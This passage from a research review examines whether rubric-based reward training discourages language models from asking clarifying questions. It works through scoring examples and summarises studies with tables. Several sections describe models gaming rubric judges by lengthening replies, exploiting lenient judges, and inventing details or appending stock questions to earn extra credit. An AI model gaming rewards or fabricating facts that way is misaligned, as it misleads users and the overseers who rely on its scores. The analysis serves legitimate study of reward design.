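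If the landlord rubric had no item for a forwarding address, for example, the reviewer might well flag the gap, and the next version of the rubric would include one. The reviewer is instructed not to raise scenarios that the user didn't describe, and it may return an empty list. But it normally reviews a full answer, because the reply in the first step has to satisfy a rubric written for a full answer. The procedure can therefore keep adding requirements for a complete answer without ever testing whether the policy should have asked a clarifying question first.

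Tkachenko and colleagues saw part of this danger. Under their prompt, a new criterion can require a specific number, name or date only if that information is in the request, follows from it by ordinary reasoning, or is common knowledge. Otherwise, they warn, a judge that only looks for the information will "reward hallucination and punish responses that flag the gap". In that case, the model should drop the criterion or reword it so that the correct behaviour passes. The landlord's date item might become "gives the leaving date or says that the tenant needs to supply it". The letter with blanks would then pass, and the clarifying question probably would too.

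This is the most direct protection in any of these procedures, but it covers only criteria that come from probing for flaws and omissions. The prompt for the five initial drafts doesn't include it, so if a draft already requires a date, the check never applies to that item.

A later step could also undo the protection. In that step, a model prunes the rubric by flagging criteria that a weak or evasive reply could satisfy. One test is whether a criterion rewards phrases like "data unavailable" over "making reasonable assumptions and producing actionable analysis". The prompt's examples of bad criteria include "Labels any assumed values as assumptions", and the suggested fix is to require the reply to state the assumed value and apply it consistently. "Does not fabricate data" is also listed as bad, because an empty reply would pass. The reworded date item could be flagged too, since a reply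 can satisfy it just by saying that the date is missing.

This rule addresses a real problem. In one example, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. One reply called this anaphylaxis and another said it could be anaphylaxis. Rubricon had added a criterion against diagnosing with absolute certainty, which reversed the order of the two replies compared with the physicians' rubric. Pruning removed that criterion and six others, and the rank correlation with the physicians' scores across eight replies rose from 0.42 to 0.93. Few people would want a model to hedge in that situation. But the same pruning removed a criterion against inventing details of the friend's medical history, which is much closer to the landlord problem.

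Rubricon can also keep a criterion that favours questions. In one example, a user in a Nigerian village asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available locally. The final rubric gives credit for inviting the user to say what procedure it is for. This is one of 25 criteria, and most of the others cover availability, safety and traditional remedies. A reply scores best if it answers first and asks at the end, as one of the sample replies did. That is probably the right approach here, since much of the advice holds for any procedure.

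Overall, the refinements bring the rubrics closer to those of experts. Completeness probing raised the average rank correlation with expert rubrics from 0.388 to 0.395 in the first round, and pruning raised it to 0.408. However, all the tests used single replies, and comparing rubrics with those of experts can't reveal a fault that both share.

### Checking a rubric for faults

Rubric designers have a name for this kind of fault. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at the company Snorkel AI, presents RIFT, a taxonomy of nine ways a rubric can fail. It draws on 85 rubrics from five sources, including checklists from Viswanathan and colleagues. Human experts wrote some of the rubrics and models wrote others. In the first of four rounds, three experts criticised rubrics in their own words. A language model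 proposed categories, which the experts revised and applied to the next batch. They stopped after 255 annotations, when further rubrics produced no new categories.

The relevant category is "misaligned", which covers criteria that grade the wrong objective or rest on incorrect assumptions. Its detailed rules include rubrics that assume context missing from the request, such as a jurisdiction or an audience, and rubrics that penalize reasonable caveats or expressions of uncertainty. The landlord rubric fits the first description because it assumes a known leaving date. It arguably fits the second too, because a reply that leaves the date blank loses points for being honest. Applying the category here goes beyond the examples Aich and colleagues give, which include a rubric that requires five academic citations in a haiku but no clarifying questions.

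Their method for measuring rubric quality might not detect the problem either. One of its main signals is the content validity ratio, which comes from educational testing. A panel of experts, here five personas played by a language model, votes on whether each criterion is essential to the task:

content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ (half the panel)

The ratio runs from −1, if nobody considers the criterion essential, to +1, if everybody does. Aich and colleagues tested it by damaging good rubrics. When they made half the criteria misaligned, the mean ratio fell by 0.65 for rubrics about professional documents and by 0.45 for those about command-line tasks. So the ratio responds to criteria that have little to do with the task.

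A leaving date is essential to a notice to a landlord, so all five panellists would probably vote for the item, giving it a perfect +1. The policy can't know the date, but the ratio measures only whether the date is essential. If the rubric lacked a date item, another RIFT category, "missing criteria", could lead a reviewer to add one.

Asking a language model to look for the fault directly is also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 identified every misaligned rubric in the test, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned were. Across all categories it was right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent for a simple statistical classifier that used the quality signals.

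### How missing context changes the verdict

Underspecified requests caused trouble for graders before rubric training became common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. GPT-4o, which could give a query more than one label, labelled 18 percent of them incomplete, 2 percent ambiguous, 19 percent subjective and 76 percent open-ended. A model can often give a good answer to an open-ended query such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" without asking anything. The incomplete and ambiguous queries, at most a fifth of the total, are the most similar to the landlord request.

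Malaviya and colleagues had three models judge whether each query needed further context, and all three agreed that 1,881 queries, or 53 percent, did. Models then wrote follow-up questions with possible answers for these queries. One question for "Is coffee good for you?" is whether the user has hypertension. Human annotators checked a sample and found about 76 percent of the questions important, so some of the missing context was probably not worth asking about.

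The experiment compared three conditions:

- Neither the models that answered nor the evaluators received any context.
- Only the evaluators received it.
- Both received it.

Evaluators then chose between replies from two models, for three pairs of models. Five language models evaluated each pair, and people contributed another 2,700 ratings. With context, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among the language models and 3 to 5 among people. Evaluators also based their choices on surface features such as style less often, by 5 to 7 points. For some pairs, the added context changed which model evaluators preferred overall.

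Without context, part of an evaluator's verdict depends on what the evaluator assumes about the user. A rubric fixes one such assumption in advance and applies it to every reply, so the grading becomes consistent even if the assumption is wrong. Reference answers have the same effect. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default replies suit users in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies better than they suit other users, although their evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately on this. A rubric based on such a reply could turn the reply's assumptions about the user into criteria.

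The study is limited as evidence about clarifying questions. It shows that the missing information can change which reply is better, but not how often a user would have preferred a question to a good guess. Its evaluators compared two replies without rubrics written in advance, and the models never had to ask for context because the experimenters either supplied it or withheld it.

### Restating what the user wants

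Mehta and colleagues argue that experts can avoid writing overly literal rubric criteria. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which is useless to this person. The experts therefore read several model responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why, before writing criteria based on that restatement.

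This is a good rule, and it solves a problem that extraction from the wording can't. It works in the Spanish example because the user's fluent summary shows their level, so a careful reader or a good policy can infer it. Asking "What is your level?" would waste the user's time, so a rubric is right to give the question no credit.

The landlord request contains no such evidence. An author might restate it as "The tenant wants to give proper notice so that the tenancy ends without a dispute." This is probably correct, but it doesn't supply the date. It may even increase the penalty on a clarifying question, because an author thinking about proper notice will give more weight to the date and the notice period. Reading several model responses first could strengthen this effect if they all contain a date.

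Experts also wrote this project's requests from scratch, so someone in the project knew what each request was for and could add any detail that the reference response needed. Rubric writers often lack that advantage. Li and colleagues took their chat questions from logs of real conversations, and the people who wrote those messages were not available to explain them, so any restatement of an underspecified message is partly a guess.

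The rule could still help if rubric authors used it to look for gaps. Someone who tries to write "The tenant is leaving on ..." and can't finish the sentence has found the missing information before writing any criteria. They could then decide whether the reply should ask a question, make a labelled assumption or leave a blank, and write the rubric to match. The rule as Mehta and colleagues describe it ends with the restatement, so it doesn't cover what to do when part of the restatement is blank.

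## Does training on rubrics make models ask less?

Training on rubrics probably makes models ask less if the rubrics describe complete answers, but no published experiment appears to test this directly. A simple test would be to count how often a policy asks clarifying questions on a set of underspecified requests, train it on rubrics written for full answers, and count again. Researchers could also skip the training and grade a question and a best-guess answer under the same real rubrics. Qin and colleagues did something similar, but they compared made-up answers with honest refusals, not with questions.

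The evidence that does exist is indirect, and it doesn't all point the same way.

### Rubrics that give credit for gathering information

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which describes rubric training with GRPO on medical consultations, starting from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. The model's score on the conversations that test whether a model asks for missing details rose from 8.5 to 37.8 after training on about 2,000 consultations, and to 50.5 after training on 28,000.

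The rubrics probably explain much of this. The prompt for writing them requires rubrics to address context gathering, along with safety, escalation and factual correctness. The model that wrote them also used examples drawn from the other 4,000 HealthBench conversations, so the training rubrics were similar in style to the test rubrics. Unlike the landlord rubric, these rubrics gave the policy an incentive to ask questions.

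It is also unclear whether the trained model asked more questions, because the score for this group includes criteria for advice and explanations. The score for emergency referrals, where asking is often the wrong thing to do, rose by almost the same amount, from 9.3 to 51.6. The score for completeness across all conversations rose from 0.8 to 48.9. A model that had only learned to write fuller answers might have made much of the same progress. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that any rubric training makes a model worse at conversations that call for questions.

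### Longer answers that judges like less

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the more common case, in which rubrics mostly list things an answer should contain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from the collection of Li and colleagues. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results.

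With the weak judge, much of the apparent improvement was not real. The researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from earlier in training. The panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in the medical run and 65 percent by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent, so the policy trained with that judge was actually learning to satisfy its rubrics.

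The strong-judge run is therefore the better test of the rubrics themselves. The panel of three judges compared replies from the trained and untrained models on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

The judges who didn't see the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the exercise on HealthBench, whose rubrics the policy had never trained on.

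| Average rating without the rubric | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

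On the medical prompts, completeness improved by about one point, while conciseness fell by almost three and relevance by about one. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The pattern on HealthBench was the same but weaker. Among the 718 HealthBench prompts without a tie, the judges preferred the trained model on 68 percent when they had the rubric and the untrained model on 57 percent when they didn't.

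Mahmoud and colleagues propose the make-up of the rubrics as the explanation. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Nearly half of the total weight was for specific assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and another 18 percent was for lists, such as three symptoms of a disease. Only 8.6 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1 percent of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5 percent on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

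Other work on rubrics describes a similar imbalance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that rubrics written before training focus more on the qualities of an ideal reply than on faults. It shares several authors with the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. In *QUBRIC* (2026), 66.6 percent of the criteria checked for specific facts before the researchers redesigned the training questions.

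These proportions give a rough estimate of how a clarifying question would score under real rubrics. A bare question contains no assertions, lists or safety disclaimers. Unless the rubric has an item for asking, the question could score only on style and communication (11.3 percent of the weight) and avoiding faults (8.6 percent), which is at most about a fifth of the points. Answers from the untrained model scored 29.2 percent, and those from the trained model scored 42.7 percent. At the start of training, the gap between a question and a typical answer would therefore be smaller than in the landlord example, but under GRPO even a small gap can be enough to discourage asking.

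Mahmoud and colleagues weren't studying questions and didn't count them. Their prompts came from collections of science and medical reasoning problems, which presumably contain most of what a model needs, so the models may have asked few questions even before training. Because a longer reply can also end with a question, the results are more informative about replies that ask and then stop. Those replies are short, so they have probably become rarer if the average reply nearly triples in length.

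The researchers call their analysis correlational. During training, replies became longer, met more presence-based criteria and contained more false claims. When they compared replies to the same prompt at different checkpoints, a reply's length had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of presence-based criteria it met, and practically zero with the share of other criteria it met. This fits their explanation, but they didn't retrain the policy with different weights or extra negative criteria to see whether the effect went away. They also ran each configuration only once.

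The size of the reversal may also depend on the judges' instructions. The judges without a rubric had instructions to "Pay special attention to factual correctness" and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. This seems reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter replies. These judges also had to rate completeness, with the lowest mark for a reply that missed nearly all the key topics. They might therefore have scored a clarifying question badly too, so their preference for the untrained model isn't evidence that they would have rated one highly.

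The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives a more controlled comparison of two ways to compute a reward from a rubric. In one, the judge ruled on each criterion separately and a formula added up the results. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. After 200 training steps, the model scored 56.19 on HealthBench Hard with the first method and 50.50 with the second, before any adjustment for length.

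The developers suggest that a single overall score stops rising once further details no longer affect the judge's impression, whereas the itemised reward keeps rising with each one, so replies keep growing. If they are right, some of the pressure towards long answers comes from adding up the item scores and not from the criteria themselves. A single score might reduce that pressure, but it wouldn't obviously improve the score of a clarifying question, which would still meet almost none of the criteria.

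### A model that learned to ask and then lost points

Another approach is to teach a model to ask and then grade it with rubrics. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) did this in *When and What to Ask*, more or less by accident, while testing whether their training had damaged the model's other abilities.

AskBench is a benchmark made by removing details from existing test questions. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. A language model plays the user and reveals a missing detail only if the model being tested asks for it. The conversation lasts at most three turns, and the last must be an answer. The part of the benchmark with missing details is called AskMind.

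Zhao and colleagues trained two models for this task from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one on dialogues in which the assistant asks for the missing details and then answers. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers and for asking about missing details. They then evaluated both models and the original on a set of ordinary tests and 500 HealthBench conversations.

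| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned on dialogues | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 conversations | 0.526 | 0.247 | 0.606 |
| Math500 (mathematics) | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.780 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.653 | 0.710 | 0.936 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.309 | 0.274 | 0.497 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 0.506 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| AskMind, correct answers | 0.332 | 0.425 | 0.615 |
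| AskMind, all missing details obtained before answering | 0.214 | 0.579 | 0.679 |
| AskMind, at least one unnecessary question | 0.003 | 0.111 | 0.030 |

The fine-tuned model lost more than half of its HealthBench score. One explanation is that it asked questions where the rubrics rewarded answers. The other scores fit this quite well. If fine-tuning had damaged the model generally, it should have done worse on mathematics and reasoning too, but it improved on three of the four ordinary tests. On the fourth, GPQA-Diamond, it dropped by about seven questions out of 198, which could easily be chance.

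If the model's ordinary answers still averaged 0.526 and a bare question scored 0.05, as in the landlord example, the model would have had to ask a question and stop in about 59 percent of the conversations for the penalty to account for the whole drop. That rate is high, but not implausible for a model that had just learned from dialogues that begin with a question.

Fine-tuning might also have made the model worse in ways that the ordinary tests can't detect. Zhao and colleagues' procedure for writing dialogues ends each one with a brief justification and a line that starts with "Final Answer". If the fine-tuned model picked up this style, it might have answered a worried patient in two or three sentences and missed most of the rubric without asking any questions. Tests of mathematics and multiple-choice questions check only the final answer, so terse answers wouldn't lower the model's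 scores on them. Zhao and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that this kind of fine-tuning generalises poorly.

The results for the model trained by reinforcement learning are evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. This model obtained the missing details more often than the fine-tuned model did, yet its HealthBench score went up. It also seems to ask questions when it doesn't need to. On IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for AI agents, the original model answered all the clear tasks directly, while the reinforcement learning model answered only 62.5 percent of them directly. (The reported percentages suggest there were only eight clear tasks, so this is weak evidence.) If it also asked unnecessary questions on HealthBench and the rubrics penalized them heavily, its score should have suffered.

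However, the rise may be partly an artefact of the judge. The model that scored the HealthBench replies, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, also supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested a model of that name on medical criteria, it wrongly gave credit in 37.1 percent of its decisions, by far the worst result in their comparison. A model trained against a lenient judge can learn which kinds of replies the judge wrongly credits. The fine-tuned model was not trained against a judge, and a lenient one would, if anything, have made its drop look smaller.

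Two breakdowns would do much to explain the drop in score. The first would sort the 500 replies into answers, questions and mixtures of the two, with an average score for each. If the fine-tuned model's full answers still scored about 0.5, then asking caused the drop. If they scored about 0.25, the model had become worse at writing answers. The second would separate HealthBench's criteria about seeking information from the rest. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) describes a filter that kept 1,498 of the 5,000 conversations because they were in English and had such criteria. A model that asks too much should gain on those criteria and lose on the ones about advice, whereas a terse model should lose on both.

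Zhao and colleagues report only the overall scores. A penalty for asking seems likely to explain part of the fine-tuned model's drop, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Even a clean result would show only that a rubric test gives lower scores to a model that asks clarifying questions. This comparison doesn't test whether a policy asks less after training on such rubrics.

### Models that already ask very little

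Rubric training can reduce a model's clarifying questions only as far as the model asks them to begin with, and Su and Cardie found low rates of asking. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. The models answered the questions in one part of the study and only judged whether each was ambiguous in another. GPT-4o identified 80.3 percent of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification in 0.5 percent of its replies to them. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 75.5 and 0.3 percent.

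These figures overstate the models' ability to recognise ambiguity, because the models also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous. GPT-4o did so for 62 percent of them, and GPT-4.1 for 52 percent. A model that misjudges so many questions would often ask for clarification needlessly if it asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more for unambiguous questions (5.4 percent) than for ambiguous ones (4.9 percent), so it wasn't responding to the ambiguity.

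The set-up probably also discouraged asking. The researchers told the models to answer, and a wrong guess about a film does the user little harm. The models asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages, which made an answer easier to find but couldn't show which film the user meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent.

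The counts are also somewhat noisy, because the labels came from a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, and are slightly inconsistent. It labelled 99.5 percent of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer and almost none as containing a question or a refusal, yet it labelled only 91.7 percent as answers with neither. That gap is larger than any of the asking rates, but it is hard to see how such errors could make a model that often asks appear to almost never ask.

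Su and Cardie suggest that training is the cause, because developers reward replies that human raters find helpful, so models learn to hide their doubts. This is a conjecture, since they tested only finished models, and it concerns human ratings rather than rubrics. The models also largely predate the spread of request-specific rubrics, so checklist rewards are unlikely to be the main reason for their behaviour.

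Experiments with an earlier kind of training give the conjecture some support. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examines how often models ask for clarification, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what the other person said, as people do to establish mutual understanding. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and measured its behaviour at several points. The longer this training went on, the less the model's use of clarification matched people's (a correlation of −0.78). Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations had no clear effect. A second method of preference training also made the three behaviours less frequent on average.

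The same study identifies a possible source in the data. In UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated preferences between replies, 13.77 percent of the preferred replies contained questions, compared with 18.35 percent of the rejected ones. Preferred replies were thus about a quarter less likely to contain questions, so training on this data tends to favour replies without them. The study is a useful precedent for rubric training because both these preferences and single-turn rubric scores ignore what the user says next. But a rubric can include an item for a good question, whereas the people or models choosing between two replies may have no instructions about questions.

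### Newer models ask more in some settings

Several studies from 2026 report asking rates for more recent models. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) covers a task in which a helper tells the model which piece to place, sometimes ambiguously. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) covers 300 sessions of simulated office work in which models could consult the user. *FinInteract* (2026) tests ambiguous financial questions and lets the model question a simulated user. The table gives their figures next to those of Su and Cardie.

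| Setting | Model | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (Su and Cardie) | GPT-4o | 0.5% of replies |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.3% of replies |
| Placing pieces from text (*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*) | GPT-4.1 | 1.6% of turns |
| | GPT-5 | 23.8% of turns |
| | GPT-5.5 | 8.8% of turns |
| Simulated office work (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*) | GPT-5.2 | 52% of sessions |
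| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% of sessions |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% of sessions |
| Ambiguous financial questions (*FinInteract*) | GPT-4o | 99% of cases |

GPT-4o almost never asked in one setting and almost always did in another. Asking rates evidently depend a great deal on whether the set-up invites questions, so a figure from one study is weak evidence of how often a model asks in general. The missing experiment would have to use the same requests and instructions before and after training, and a prompt that makes the model ask every time, or never, could hide a real change.

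In the piece-placing task, where the conditions were the same for all three models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both asked more than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 asked much less than GPT-5. This doesn't show that rubric training caused the drop, because the study compares finished products, which can differ in their data, their instructions about style and every stage of their training. GPT-5.5 might also have needed to ask less often because it understood the instructions better.

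Asking more doesn't always improve results. In the simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in more than twice as many sessions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed the task in only 3 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for Claude. In the financial test, GPT-4o asked 4.7 questions on average but often failed to use the replies, and 87 percent of its errors in the interactive setting came from declining to commit to an answer.

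For programming, the evidence suggests that models still ask too few questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models ambiguous requirements and compares the number of questions they ask with the number the task needs. Nearly all of them asked too few, with large shortfalls for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Letting a model reason at length before replying improved its code but didn't make it ask more, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions. The study interprets this as the model using the extra reasoning to work out an interpretation it has already chosen. A reward for complete answers could produce that habit, but so could training on programming problems that contain everything the model needs.

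## Can a rubric for a single reply give credit for a good question?

A rubric for a single reply can give credit for a good question if it includes criteria for what the reply should do when information is missing. The four main ways to repair a rubric are to add criteria for seeking context, grade questions on a separate rubric, group criteria so that they count only together, or rewrite the request so that no information is missing. Most of these help a partial answer that ends with a question more than a question on its own, and a policy can game most of them.

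### Criteria for seeking context

HealthBench already has criteria that give credit for clarifying questions. One of its seven conversation themes, context seeking, tests whether a model asks for missing details. HealthBench also labels every criterion with one of five qualities. The label "context awareness" covers clarifying questions, along with things like adapting to the user's role and region.

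*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." Two criteria written by physicians apply, each worth 5 points. One calls for a clear and suitably urgent recommendation to seek care. The other requires the reply to ask for the context that decides whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give conditional guidance for the likely scenarios. "How old is your baby, and what is the temperature?" would meet the second criterion but probably not the first, so it would score 0.50. Adding "If your baby is under three months old, see a doctor today" would probably earn the other 5 points. That seems right, because the parent of a newborn shouldn't have to wait for a second reply to learn this.

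Other HealthBench criteria give no points for asking a question. In one conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce, a user demands a final answer about the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. A reply earns points for a hedged or conditional answer and for recommending professional advice. A question would not help here, because the user has already refused to answer it.

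Many models do badly on context awareness. On HealthBench Hard, Ravichandran and colleagues report scores of 0.16 for Grok 3 and 0.62 for DR. INFO, their own company's medical assistant. On a sample of 100 of these conversations, two rival assistants, OpenEvidence and Pathway, scored 0.35 and 0.28, each one's lowest score among the five qualities. These gaps are only rough, because the company has an interest in the result and read the Grok figure off a published chart.

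A good score on the context-seeking theme doesn't necessarily mean that a model asks questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, on 495 questions from this theme. It counted only the criteria for accuracy and completeness, and the summaries still earned 35.2 percent of the available points. Judging whether a reply sought the right context is also hard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured agreement with physicians' verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1. For context seeking, the judge model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.61, but the average physician scored only 0.64.

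For the landlord email, a developer could add an item worth 10 points, the highest weight in HealthBench, for asking about the leaving date. They could instead reword the items for the date, the notice period and the forwarding address, using wording like Rubricon's. If the user hadn't supplied a detail, its item would give credit for asking about it or leaving a marked blank, as long as the reply didn't make the detail up. The table shows the scores under HealthBench's rule. In each case, the question asks about the date and the notice period.

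| Reply | Original rubric | 10 points added for asking | Reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with invented date | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Letter with blanks, plus the question | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Bare question | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Letter with invented date, plus the question | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The added item backfires because the highest-scoring reply is now the letter with invented details and a question underneath, which earns points both for giving a date and for asking about it. A policy could learn to end every letter with such a question. The reworded items avoid this problem because no reply can earn the same points twice. They also score the question alone slightly above the invented letter, and even a small lead matters under GRPO.

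However, each reworded item has two parts, asking for the detail and not inventing it, and the judge has to check both. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly given credit during training. In 32.9 percent of them, the criterion required two things and the reply had done only one. If the judge made this mistake on the date and the notice period, the score for the letter with invented details and a question would rise from 0.35 to 0.70, still below the score for the letter with blanks.

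Writing such items for every request takes a lot of work. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed about 5,000 HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones. A model selects the relevant ones for each conversation, 11.5 on average. A reply gets +1 for each good criterion it meets and −1 for each bad one, and the reward is the average over the selected criteria. Several of them deal with missing information:

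- The reply asks for clarification if the task is underspecified.
- The reply gives no definitive answer that the missing information makes unsafe or inaccurate.
- For any part it can't complete, the reply seeks the missing context or answers conditionally, and it still completes the parts it can.

The third item describes a scoped partial answer well. A bare question about the landlord email would fail it, since the policy could have written the rest of the letter. The bare question would also trigger a negative criterion for not addressing the task completely. Suppose the selected criteria are these four plus the one against inventing facts. The letter with blanks and a question would score 0.80, the bare question 0.40 and the invented letter 0. Adding a stock question to the invented letter would still raise its score to 0.40, the same as the bare question.

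When the researchers put the selected criteria into GPT-5's prompt, its context-awareness score on health data tasks rose from 0.225 to 0.497, by far the largest gain among the five qualities. Its completeness score also rose, from 0.573 to 0.593. But the criteria came from the same group of HealthBench rubrics that graded the replies, so GPT-5 was more or less given a summary of the test. The experiment also involved no training, which is when gaming develops. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues warn that a policy trained on such criteria could learn to use templated phrases and excessive disclaimers.

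Any criterion for underspecified requests also needs a way to identify them. In Su and Cardie's study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both classified more than half of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous. A selector or judge that made the same error would reward needless clarifying questions.

Developers can also get criteria that reward questions by changing the reference replies. For the last stage of rubric training in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, four models wrote reference replies with instructions to ask focused questions about missing information when needed and not to invent facts about the patient. Another model then wrote each rubric from these references and the policy's own attempts. The training conversations suited this approach because the simulated users held back some of what they knew. The score on HealthBench Hard rose from 22.95 to 41.87 for the version that doesn't reason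 at length before replying. This gain reflects the whole training recipe and every type of criterion, so it is only weak evidence that the model learned to ask questions.

### A separate rubric for questions

A developer could also write two rubrics for each request, one for answers and one for questions, and grade each reply with the one that matches. Nobody seems to have built this for single replies, but some of the parts exist.

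One part of such a rubric is a way to recognise how a reply handles a gap in the request. Wen and colleagues use a judge prompt that sorts replies into those that ask a clarifying question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. Another part is a way to score the questions themselves. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores information seeking from 1 to 5. Before scoring, the evaluator lists which requests for information are essential and which are merely useful. A reply that misses an essential request scores at most 2, and one that covers them all but prioritises poorly scores 3.

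The closest working system is the reinforcement learning that Zhao and colleagues used for AskBench. Before the last turn, the policy gets −2.0 for answering, −0.8 for a question that targets none of the missing details, 0.8 for one that targets some of them and 1.0 for one that targets them all. On the last turn, the reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The turn determines which rubric applies, so the policy can't choose its rubric by asking or answering. This works because the researchers removed details from every request, so asking first is always right.

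If the policy can choose between asking and answering, the developer has to make the two scores comparable. Suppose the landlord request has an asking rubric with 6 points for the date, 3 for the notice period and 1 for brevity. The bare question scores 1.00 on that rubric, and the invented letter scores 0.70 on the answering rubric. But a good question is much easier to write than a good letter. If both rubrics go up to 1.00, the policy has an incentive to ask whenever a question can get full marks, even if it saves the user very little trouble. The clinical reasoning rubric warns evaluators not to assume that ratings from different kinds of task are equivalent. GRPO automatically treats them as equivalent, because it compares every reply in a group with the same average.

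The developer could cap the question's score for each request, perhaps at 0.90 for the landlord email and 0 for "What is the capital of France?" If the cap for the landlord email were below 0.70, the invented letter would again score higher than the question. The result therefore depends mostly on the cap, and to set it the developer has to decide in advance how much a question is worth.

Replies that both answer and ask a question are also difficult to score. The letter with blanks and a question gets 0.55 as an answer but 0.90 as a question. If the higher score counts, this reply ties with the bare question, and the policy gets no extra reward for writing the letter. The invented letter with a question would also get 0.90 unless the penalty for invention applied to both scores. Adding the two scores would reward the partial letter, but it would also bring back the incentive to attach a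 stock question to every answer.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) calls the grouped scoring introduced earlier "ProRubric". Before training, a model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 items into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that earns the group nothing no matter what else the reply contains. The judge gives one verdict per group.

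In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combines 32 items into four groups that cover recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. A reply fails the first group if it doesn't advise the user to get urgent medical attention. A reply that only asked "Where exactly does it hurt?" would almost certainly earn none of the 233 points, and it should earn none, as with the haemophilia patient.

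Grouping items changes which improvements raise the reward most. Under a plain sum, if a policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet an item, its expected reward rises by a tenth of that item's weight. In a group, the gain is a tenth of the whole group's weight, multiplied by the chance that the reply meets all the other items. If there are three other items and each is met half the time, independently, that chance is one in eight. If each is met 90 percent of the time, it is 73 percent. The policy therefore gains little from meeting easy items in a group it usually fails, and a lot from meeting the only item its replies usually miss.

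The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical requests and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. Four of these 34 criteria concern context seeking.

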